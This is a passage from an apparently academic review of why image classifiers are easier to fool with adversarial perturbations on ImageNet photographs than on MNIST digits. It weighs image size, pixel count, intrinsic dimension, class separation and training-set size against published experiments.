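Preliminary tests by Kunhardt and colleagues give some indication of the effect of image size. Networks were slightly less robust on an enlarged colour version of MNIST, which has about four times as many input values, than on ordinary MNIST. The difference was small compared with the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it might have been caused by differences between the networks' architectures.

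Pan and Zufelt resized the images in all five data sets and retrained the networks at each size. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they used 14, 28 and 56 pixels per side, and the networks trained on the smallest images were the most robust under every attack, with one exception. They proposed that small images give the attacker fewer pixels to alter, or that they discourage the network from overfitting.

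The photographs didn't follow this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the original 32-pixel images did better than the 16-pixel and 64-pixel versions. Shrinking these photographs removes details that a network needs to distinguish 100 classes, which could offset any benefit of having fewer pixels. The CIFAR-10 results are only suggestive. Networks trained from scratch on resized images never exceeded 65% accuracy, so Pan and Zufelt had to start from weights learned at the original size, which probably left the networks poorly adapted to the new one.

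On ImageNet, they compared images of 56, 112 and 224 pixels per side. Without a defence, accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.1% at every size and below 5% at every contrast level. They rightly drew no conclusion from such small differences. The perturbation budgets were too large to show whether size or contrast mattered. The smallest was 2/255, or about 0.008, while Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 0.004 for an untargeted attack on Inception v3. Measuring the smallest successful distortion for each photograph would have avoided the problem.

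When Pan and Zufelt filtered or compressed ImageNet images before classification, accuracy under attack did vary with image size and contrast. Accuracy dropped less on larger photographs at small perturbation budgets, but it fell faster as the budget grew. With one type of filtering, higher contrast also helped under every attack. These results are weak evidence about undefended classifiers because they depend on both the network's vulnerability and how well the filter works on images of different sizes and contrasts.

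Enlarging a photograph doesn't always make a network easier to fool. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) adversarially trained networks on 224-pixel images, then tested them at several image sizes. Under L-infinity attacks, the networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels.

### The number of classes and the background

ImageNet's thousand classes might also make networks trained on it easier to fool. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained networks on increasing numbers of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers. Robustness tended to fall as classes were added, with some random variation. Adding a class also adds training images, but *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same trend under FGSM when it kept the total at 10,000 training images.

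*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) used a neater control, keeping all the images and merging classes under shared labels. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six changed robust accuracy little, but reducing it to four or two raised it considerably. The comparison stops at ten classes, so it doesn't show how robustness changes between ten and a thousand.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) found the opposite on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained to distinguish ten classes were more robust than networks trained to distinguish two groups of those classes, when both were tested on the two-group task. The papers may disagree because *Feature Averaging* added up the class scores in each group, while *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* compared one class with all the others. With more labels, an attacker has more wrong answers to aim for, but the network may also learn more useful features.

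Plain backgrounds are another possible explanation, because every MNIST digit has the same one. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) replaced the backgrounds of 1,000 CIFAR-10 cat photographs with white. An adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while its accuracy on unattacked photographs rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The network was unchanged, so the gains must come from the images. However, the most robust cat photographs in the test set already had white backgrounds, so other plain colours might have helped less.

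### Controlled changes to full-size photographs

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ran one of the few controlled experiments that change full-size ImageNet images. They described each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and swapped the coarse patterns with the fine ones. They did the same to MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained networks on the swapped images. They then measured the distance to the decision boundary at different levels of fineness, using a version of DeepFool that could add only patterns of the chosen level.

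With the original images, the MNIST and ImageNet networks were much easier to fool with coarse patterns than with fine ones. After the swap, the vulnerable directions moved towards the fine patterns for both. The architectures did not change, so these directions depend on where the training images carry information about their labels.

The swap is a better-controlled intervention than smoothing or saturation because it is reversible and leaves the L2 distance between any two images unchanged. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that LeNet's clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.34% on swapped digits and 99.35% on the originals. A ResNet-50 trained on swapped ImageNet photographs reached 68.12%.

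This experiment explains the direction of the shortest distortions better than their size. MNIST and ImageNet classifiers are both more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones, so this sensitivity can't be what makes MNIST classifiers harder to fool. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the distance to the boundary varies much less between coarse and fine patterns, so results from its small photographs may not carry over to ImageNet's larger ones.

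*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) simplified the task by training networks to distinguish just two classes, dogs and churches, in ImageNet photographs at several resolutions. Vulnerability still increased with resolution, so the effect doesn't require many classes.

None of these experiments tests whether near-binary pixels would protect an undefended, thousand-class ImageNet network, although Ding and colleagues' saturation method could be applied to photographs of any size. Such a test would require retraining the network at each level of saturation and searching for the smallest distortion that makes it misclassify each photograph, because accuracy under the fixed budgets that Pan and Zufelt used was too close to zero to compare.

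## Whether the number of pixels explains the difference

A typical ImageNet network takes 192 times as many pixel values as input as an MNIST network. The more values an attacker can alter, the less each one may need to change, so image size alone could make photographs easier to attack. Pan and Zufelt's resizing tests didn't settle whether it does. There are also two theoretical arguments, one about how networks weight their inputs and the other about how images fill the space of possible inputs.

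### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose score for an image x is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding a distortion η changes the score by w·η. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to move every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This gives

change in score = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · m · d,

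where d is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight. The L-infinity distance is ε however large the image is, but the number of contributions grows with d.

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all similar in size, noise typically changes the score by about ε · m · √d. The attacker's distortion is then √d times as effective as noise, or 28 times on MNIST and 388 times on ImageNet. This fits Tabacof and Valle's finding that noise as large as an adversarial distortion seldom changed the label of an original image.

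Even in MNIST's 784-pixel images, changes to individual pixels can add up to a misclassification. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a logistic regression classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. For this kind of classifier, FGSM is the best attack within an L-infinity budget. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

How much a larger image helps the attacker depends on the weights:

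- If the average weight stays the same, going from 784 to 150,528 values multiplies the change in score by 192. The attacker then needs only 1/192 of the distortion per value.
- If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d, the change in score grows as √d. The square root of 192 is about 14, so the attacker needs about one-fourteenth of the distortion per value.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that a layer's typical weights do shrink in this way, so the fourteenfold figure is more realistic. This shrinking also implies that the L2 length of the distortion, ε√d, is the same at both sizes. The calculation assumes that the score must change by the same amount on both data sets before the label changes.

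### The prediction and the measurements

The prediction is close to what Tabacof and Valle found: distortions were ten to twelve times as large per value on MNIST as on ImageNet, and similar in L2 length. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and one matching ratio could be a coincidence. CIFAR-10 images are intermediate in size, so they allow a further check. The table compares the square-root rule with Carlini and Wagner's averages for random targets. Their ImageNet network takes 268,203 input values, so the predicted overall ratio is 18.5 rather than 14.

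| Comparison | Predicted ratio per value | Measured ratio, RMS | Measured ratio, L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST ÷ CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 11 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 ÷ ImageNet | 9.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| MNIST ÷ ImageNet | 18.5 | 34 | 27 |

The rule predicts the overall gap to within a factor of two, but it incorrectly predicts where the gap arises. Most of the gap is between MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets whose images are closest in size.

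Weng and colleagues' measurements fit the rule better for photographs than for digits. Their L2 distortions were broadly similar on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the change per value fell roughly as predicted from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. But the L2 distortions on MNIST were about three to five times as large as on CIFAR-10. Image size could therefore explain much of the difference between small and large photographs, but not why digits are so much harder to attack than small photographs.

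### Why ordinary networks become more sensitive

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the linear argument to deep networks. For a small distortion, the increase in a network's error is approximately

increase in error ≈ ε · (sum of the absolute derivatives of the error with respect to each pixel value),

if the attacker has an L-infinity budget of ε. To keep this sum constant as images grow, the average derivative would have to shrink as 1/d. The usual way of choosing a network's starting weights makes it shrink only as 1/√d.

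Programmers normally draw these weights at random, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. This keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer, and much smaller weights would make a deep network impossible to train. The effect on the derivatives follows in three steps:

1. The derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any unit along it is inactive.
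2. The weights are random and independent, so the cross-terms between paths vanish on average. What remains is the number of paths multiplied by the average squared contribution of one path.
3. A weight contributes 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs, and the chance that a unit is active contributes a half. When these factors are multiplied together, the numbers of inputs cancel against the number of paths, except for a factor of 1/d.

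Each squared derivative is therefore about 1/d, so each derivative is about 1/√d in size, whatever the depth or width of the network. The sizes of all d derivatives add up to about √d, as in the linear case.

This proof assumes that each unit is active half the time regardless of its weights, and that every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. Fully connected networks meet the condition on connections, and convolutional networks meet it except at the image edges. The proof doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which some connections skip layers, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected the same principles to apply. Layers that average neighbouring values reduce the derivatives.

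The proof's larger gap is that it covers only untrained networks. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. They then attacked the networks with PGD, limiting perturbations to 0.08% of the pixel range.

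After ordinary training, the sum of the derivatives still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks were easier to fool on larger images. Accuracy on unattacked images didn't depend on size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect of size and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that strength. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then essentially the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

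A linear classifier shows how ordinary training can leave this weakness in place. When every pixel becomes a block of identical copies, all the weights in a block receive identical updates during training, so the random differences between their starting values never change. These differences cancel out on every ordinary enlarged image and don't reduce accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them by altering the copies separately. In adversarial training, the differences do affect the loss, because the copies in an attacked image are no longer identical. Deep networks are more complicated, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger derivatives on test images than on training images, and the discrepancy grew as √d. They suggested that networks may revert to their initial properties away from the training images.

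Extra pixels in a real photograph add information that copied pixels don't. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore merged similar ImageNet classes into 12, with about 80,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank the photographs to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way as before. But with adversarial training, the full-size photographs gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than the shrunken ones. Larger images are evidently a disadvantage only if training leaves the network sensitive to changes that real images don't contain.

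### Why high-dimensional geometry might make attacks unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked what limits apply to every possible classifier, however well someone trains it. Their argument begins with a sphere. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and a band 0.1 wide below the equator together cover 55% of the surface. In many dimensions, the same band covers almost all of the southern hemisphere. A band of width ε leaves uncovered at most

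√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of a sphere in n-dimensional space. In 784 dimensions, a band 0.103 wide is enough to leave at most 1% uncovered. In 150,528 dimensions, 0.0074 is enough, which is again about one-fourteenth.

Extending the result from hemispheres to classifiers requires an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that among all regions covering half of the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when its edge moves outwards by a given distance. Suppose a classifier gives one label to less than half of the sphere. The other labels together cover more than half, so nearly every point on the sphere is close to a point with one of those labels. A small change is therefore enough to move most points with the original label across the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

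Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 occupy a cube instead, for which a similar result holds. The share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly and that withstand every distortion of L2 length ε is at most

U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

provided that the class's label covers no more than half of the cube. (Shafahi and colleagues' theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected this to π from the proof.)

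U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube and increases as they cluster. With U = 1, the formula gives a limit much like the one Ding and colleagues described for evenly spread images. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, so if U stayed the same, the limit on L2 length would be the same for small and large images, and the change per value would shrink as 1/√d, as in the linear argument. The formula limits only the length of the distortion, and the distortion could be concentrated in a few pixels, so we can infer much less from it about L-infinity attacks.

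Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so real images are heavily clustered, which is the same difficulty as before. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube a class occupies by drawing a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which they vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the box's volume averaged about exp(−0.80n), where n is the number of values in an image. At 96 by 96, it averaged about exp(−2.91n).

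Such small volumes make U very large. For the 32-pixel seed photographs, the theorem guarantees an adversarial example only if the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly 0.80/π, or 0.25, which is an RMS distortion of half the full pixel range. Real attacks in the same study typically needed a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less. The estimates come from rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies of a few hundred photographs per class, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the guarantee to apply at the distortion real attacks needed.

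Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly objected that image distributions become more concentrated at higher resolutions, so a larger picture should help a classifier. They concluded that the classifiers are probably at fault. The same geometric argument can also apply to networks without assuming that images are evenly spread. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that random convolutional networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples. Like Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' proof, however, this proof concerns untrained networks.

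### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether pixel count by itself makes images vulnerable, though they didn't claim that it does. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, producing 56 by 56 images for b = 2 and 112 by 112 images for b = 4. They changed only the network's fully connected layer to fit the new sizes.

With ordinary training, enlarging the images was enough to make the classifiers far more susceptible. Shafahi and colleagues measured distortions by L2 length, and under the square-root rule, the L2 distortion needed to fool a classifier should stay the same as images grow. The change needed per pixel value must therefore have fallen faster than the rule predicts.

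With adversarial training, however, each doubling of the image's width doubled the L2 distortion that the network could withstand, so the change it could withstand per pixel stayed the same.

Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier behaves the same way. One half of the proof uses a classifier that averages each b × b block to recover the small image and then applies a robust MNIST classifier. Averaging reduces the distortion's L2 length by a factor of at least b, so an attacker who needs a length of ε on the original digit needs at least bε on the enlarged one. A more robust classifier therefore exists for enlarged digits, and adversarial training can get close to it, so the weakness of ordinary networks on these digits comes from how they are trained.

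They then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. The inputs have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072), and both data sets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more susceptible, with or without adversarial training. This is direct evidence that pixel count doesn't explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pixel count could still contribute to the gap between MNIST and ImageNet, where the sizes differ far more.

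Shafahi and colleagues attributed the CIFAR-10 result to a lower U, which they didn't measure. Photographs are more varied than digits and their neighbouring pixels are less alike, so their classes are more spread out. But the photographs also differ from the digits in contrast and in how many pixels are near black or white.

Ordinary MNIST networks also do not seem close to any limit set by the geometry of the digits. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) constructs a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded with an average L2 perturbation of only 1.36 for the easiest target. If both figures use the same pixel scale, the geometry would allow a classifier with 1% error to be almost five times as robust as the one they attacked.

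### Pixels and independent ways of varying

The results for enlarged digits and photographs can be reconciled by distinguishing the number of pixels from the images' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which they vary. A digit can vary in slant, stroke width and the shape of its curves. Enlarging it adds pixels but no new ways of varying. A photograph of the same size can also vary in lighting, colour, viewpoint, background and the object itself.

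Researchers often estimate intrinsic dimension around a single image. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) describes this local dimension as the minimum number of hidden variables needed to describe a data point. It can be inferred from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the local dimension is k, the number of images within a distance r grows as r^k, so the thousandth-nearest neighbour is 1000^(1/k) times as far away as the nearest. That is 32 times as far in two dimensions but only 1.4 times in twenty. When nearly all neighbours are about equally far away, a relatively small move can change which one is nearest.

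Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues argued in 2017 that vulnerability to adversarial perturbation increases with intrinsic dimensionality, and published further theoretical evidence in 2020. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (2020) refines their 2020 result by deriving the exact distribution of the distortion needed, relative to the distances between items. The average distortion needed falls as local intrinsic dimensionality rises. This theory concerns searches for the nearest item in a collection, so it explains a neural network's behaviour only by analogy.

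*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of photographs, which is the number of ways in which they vary. Classes of CIFAR-10 photographs had about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method, and ImageNet classes had roughly 20. ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels, so intrinsic dimension grows far more slowly than pixel count. This could be why Carlini and Wagner found a smaller gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than the square-root rule predicts. The estimates cover only photographs, so they don't test whether digits have a lower intrinsic dimension.

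They also estimated the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled the region by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was confident of the class. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, and for an ImageNet network in more than 130,000 of 150,528. A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any image, including images of other classes.

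Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, and images lay farther from those regions. The correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other, because adversarial training could change both. The sampling method also favours high estimates of dimension, because an image that starts as static and needs little alteration remains mostly static, which varies in every dimension. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, the squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region fills the space. The remaining distance is about 7, whereas Carlini and Wagner fooled a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations whose average L2 length was 0.33.

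Still, the estimates suggest how pixel count and intrinsic dimension could both matter. Training images constrain a network mainly in the few directions in which they vary. Every added pixel gives the attacker another direction in which to change the image, and ordinary training may leave the network's response to that change largely unconstrained.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tabacof and Valle's doubts about linearity came from comparing two MNIST classifiers. Both took the same 784 pixel values as input, so the doubts have little bearing on whether pixel count matters. Under the linear argument, the two classifiers can still differ in the size of their weights and in how much their scores must change to alter the prediction.

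*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) challenged the explanation using the ImageNet networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. Earlier support for it had come from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the object is centred and has a fixed scale. Objects in ImageNet photographs vary in position and size, which let Luo and colleagues test whether the distortion's location in the image mattered.

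Researchers made a distortion for the whole photograph and then kept only the part on the object or only the part on the background. The part on the object lowered accuracy almost as much as the full distortion. With only the background part, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. If the network were one fixed linear classifier, the positions where distortion lowers accuracy most wouldn't depend on where the object was.

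Luo and colleagues also compared the network's response to the distortion alone with the change in its response when the distortion was added to the photograph. These would be equal in a linear network, but they were unrelated. While the distortion was small, however, the score changed almost linearly with its size. They proposed that ImageNet networks are linear only for small changes to regions containing an object that the network recognises. Elsewhere, many of the network's units may be inactive, and small changes to an inactive unit's inputs have no effect.

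This narrows the linear argument but doesn't overturn it, because an adversarial example needs only small changes. Still, the full pixel count may overstate the number of useful inputs. If an object covers a quarter of a 224 by 224 photograph and only those pixels matter, the attacker has 37,632 useful values. The square-root rule then predicts a sevenfold gap per value compared with MNIST, instead of a fourteenfold one. This comparison still counts every MNIST pixel, although much of a digit image is background too.

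### Photographs at several sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of image size on three datasets, none of them MNIST or ImageNet: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures labelled by which of ten generators made them. They shrank the originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each on images of one size. For each network, they measured the mean squared distortion that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

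For the most robust network at each size, this distortion fell by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on generated pictures as the width grew from 64 to 400 pixels. The number of values grew 39-fold, so the square-root rule predicts a 39-fold fall in mean squared distortion. The undefended networks varied widely around that prediction:

| Undefended network | Fall in mean squared distortion, food | Fall in mean squared distortion, generated pictures |
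| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet | 28 times | 92 times |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 times | 132 times |
| EfficientNet | 14 times | 8.4 times |
| CLIP | 6.5 times | 26 times |

Every network became easier to fool, but by factors ranging from 6.5 to 132, so the rule predicts the direction of the effect and only roughly its magnitude. The task also seems to matter. Identifying an image generator probably depends on faint traces in the fine detail, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggested that image size has a larger effect when the evidence for a label is weak.

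The CLIP results show that the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation even in this study. CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so it had the same number of inputs whether a picture started at 64 or 400 pixels per side. Yet the pictures that started larger were easier to attack. They contain finer detail, which gives a network more to learn from and may lead it to rely on patterns that a small distortion can alter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not determine whether the effect of size comes mainly from geometry and the images or from the design of the networks.

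## Whether class separation and training data explain the difference

MNIST classifiers might be harder to attack than ImageNet classifiers because the ten digit classes lie far apart, or because 60,000 training images cover handwritten digits better than they would cover photographs. Neither explanation depends directly on the number of pixels.

### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between classes in four data sets. In the paper, a data set is r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart, so a distortion smaller than r can't move an image halfway to another class.

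For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using L-infinity distance. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes such as cats and dogs. Their networks for Restricted ImageNet take images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data set | Budget in their tests | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the first distance ÷ budget |
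| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels.

Every value in the last column is above 1, so the classes are far enough apart for their budgets. This remains true at larger budgets. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) compares MNIST's r of 0.369 with the common budget of 0.3, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 5.7 at a budget of 4/255. MNIST has the smallest class separation relative to these budgets.

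The MNIST classes are about 3.5 times as far apart as those of CIFAR-10 and four times as far apart as those of Restricted ImageNet. The difference in robustness is larger. For the easiest target, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L-infinity distortion of 0.13 on MNIST and 0.0092 on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 14. These distortions were about 35% of r on MNIST and about 9% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough, because r comes from the closest pair of images and the distortions are averages. Still, it suggests that separation could account for a factor of three or four at most, and that the CIFAR-10 network also fell much further short of the robustness its class separation allowed.

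MNIST's classes are far apart partly because its pixels are near-binary. Two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is almost black in one and almost white in the other, so their L-infinity distance is close to the maximum of 1. In fully binarised images, any two images that differ at all are exactly 1 apart. By this measure, class separation and near-binary pixels are nearly the same explanation. In their contrast experiment, which used L2 distance, Ding and colleagues found that robustness differed even between versions of MNIST with equally distant classes.

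Restricted ImageNet only partly shows how far apart the classes are in the full data set. Shrinking photographs by averaging their pixels can't increase the largest pixel difference between two of them, so the same photographs at full size would be at least as far apart. But the full data set has more photographs and many more labels, so its closest pair of differently labelled images could be closer.

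### From separated classes to a robust network

Yang and colleagues proved that an r-separated data set always has a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands every distortion smaller than r:

1. Measure the distance from an image to each class, meaning to the nearest image that could occur in that class. Choose the label with the smallest distance.
2. An undistorted image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class.
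3. A distortion smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r. The distance to the cats stays below r, and every other distance stays above r, so the label survives.

Building this classifier would require every image that could occur in each class, while a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a cat might be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it. The separation figures don't rule this out, since they show only that the nearest dog isn't extremely close.

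To check that neural networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues also trained some networks on the test images. Robust accuracy on those images reached 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10, at the perturbation budgets in the table. The results were very different without the test images, and the last column below shows how far robust accuracy fell from training images to test images after adversarial training.

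| Data set | Budget | Robust accuracy, normal training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Fall from training to test (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 59.8% | 97.2% | 2.7 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 86.0% | 98.0% | 1.9 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 2.7% | 54.2% | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.0% | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 7.9% | 82.3% | 8.2 |

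The normally trained networks are most like the ones Tabacof and Valle compared. On Restricted ImageNet, such a network was nearly always fooled at one-twentieth of the perturbation budget that the MNIST networks mostly withstood. A fourfold difference in class separation is too small to explain that gap.

SVHN shares MNIST's task of recognising ten digits and has slightly more training images (73,257), but a normally trained SVHN network kept only 2.7% accuracy at less than a third of the MNIST perturbation budget. Learning to recognise digits evidently doesn't make a network robust when the digits appear in ordinary photographs. The networks' architectures also differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the images.

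Yang and colleagues also estimated how steeply each network's outputs change near a test image. The proof requires a classifier whose outputs change at a rate of at most 1/r. For normally trained networks, the estimated rate was 23 and 67 on MNIST, 426 on CIFAR-10 and about 32,000 on Restricted ImageNet. These numbers depend on the scale of each network's outputs, so their ratios mean little. But adversarial training lowered the rate on every data set, while normal training does nothing in particular to keep it low.

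Even a training method designed for robustness can fail on separated classes. Interval bound propagation trains a network by tracking the range of values that each unit could take under attack. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* cites a proof that, with a conventional network, this method can't guarantee perfect robustness to perturbations of size up to r on a certain data set of only three separated points.

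### The number and likeness of the classes

An untargeted attack succeeds at the nearest boundary with any other label. Suppose that a linear classifier gives label j the score s_j = w_j·x + b_j, and that c is the current label. The L2 distance the attacker must cover is then

distance = the smallest value of (s_c − s_j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖ over all wrong labels j.

Each extra label adds another candidate to this minimum, so if the existing weights stay the same, it can lower the minimum but can't raise it. ImageNet's extra labels include many similar classes, such as the husky and the malamute, while most wrong digits look quite different from the original digit.

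Targeted attacks allow a fairer comparison because the attacker has to reach one particular label on either data set. In Carlini and Wagner's results, switching from the easiest target to a random one reduced the gap between MNIST and ImageNet from a factor of 33 to 27 in L-infinity, and from 4.3 to 1.8 in L2. Nearby classes therefore seem to explain little of the L-infinity gap but more of the L2 gap. Random targets can also overcorrect, which may have hidden part of the gap in Tabacof and Valle's experiment.

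The Restricted ImageNet result is further evidence against the class-count explanation. That data set has one fewer class than MNIST, and its classes are broad, but the normally trained network was still easy to fool.

*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* tested the effect of the number of labels directly by merging CIFAR-10 classes while keeping the images fixed. Adding labels also creates more boundaries for an attack to cross, so the paper counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of one chosen class, whatever other labels the network had learned. Robust accuracy still fell as labels were added, on average over 20 random orderings of the classes. Training on more labels had therefore made that one boundary easier to cross.

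The effect on a full ten-class task was small. The same paper replaced a ten-class network with ten separate networks, each distinguishing one class from the rest. Under an L-infinity PGD attack, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one to three percentage points, depending on the architecture, and on MNIST from 95.8% to 95.9%.

All these networks had adversarial training, and networks with normal training may behave differently. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained one network on the detailed labels of CIFAR-100 and another on its broader categories, then added up the first network's scores within each category. The network trained on detailed labels was harder to fool on the broad task at every perturbation budget. This agrees with *Feature Averaging*, which used MNIST for a two-class task, telling odd digits from even ones.

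The explanation remains untested at ImageNet's scale. Researchers could test it by merging ImageNet's labels into ten groups, retraining the network, and comparing the smallest distortions that cause the original and retrained networks to misclassify the same photographs.

### How many training images robustness takes

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have similar numbers of training images, 60,000 and 50,000, so the count alone can't explain why their networks differ. But the two tasks may require different numbers of images. The CIFAR-10 network in Yang and colleagues' table withstood attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of its test images, so much of the resistance it learned in training did not carry over to new images.

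Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two artificial data sets for which they could calculate the number of training images required. The first is a Gaussian model with two classes, whose average images are θ and −θ, with pixel values typically about 1 in magnitude. Each image is its class average plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. They set σ to a small constant times d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixels, so in a large image the noise in each pixel can far exceed the signal.

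A single training image is enough to classify new images with at most 1% error. Use the training image, multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), as the weights of a linear classifier. The following rough calculation shows why this works and why the classifier isn't robust:

1. Over all the pixels, the signal in a new image's score adds up to about d. The noise partly cancels, leaving about σ²√d. With the chosen σ, that is a small constant times d, so the signal wins.
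2. An attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. The weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the score changes by about ε · σ · d. In a large enough image this exceeds the signal.
3. Averaging n training images divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attack stops working once √n exceeds about ε · σ, which means that n must be roughly ε²√d, up to a constant.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d images, every method has a robust error close to one half on average, the same as giving every image the same label. For a fixed perturbation size ε, the gap between the number of images needed for ordinary and robust learning therefore grows roughly as √d, which is 28 for an MNIST-sized image and 388 for a typical ImageNet input.

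These factors don't translate into numbers of photographs, because the constants are unknown and real pixels aren't independent. Schmidt and colleagues also acknowledged that real images may contain less noise than the model assumes. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, compared with about 6,000 for MNIST. If robust learning on photographs needs more images per class, ImageNet's larger total may not be enough.

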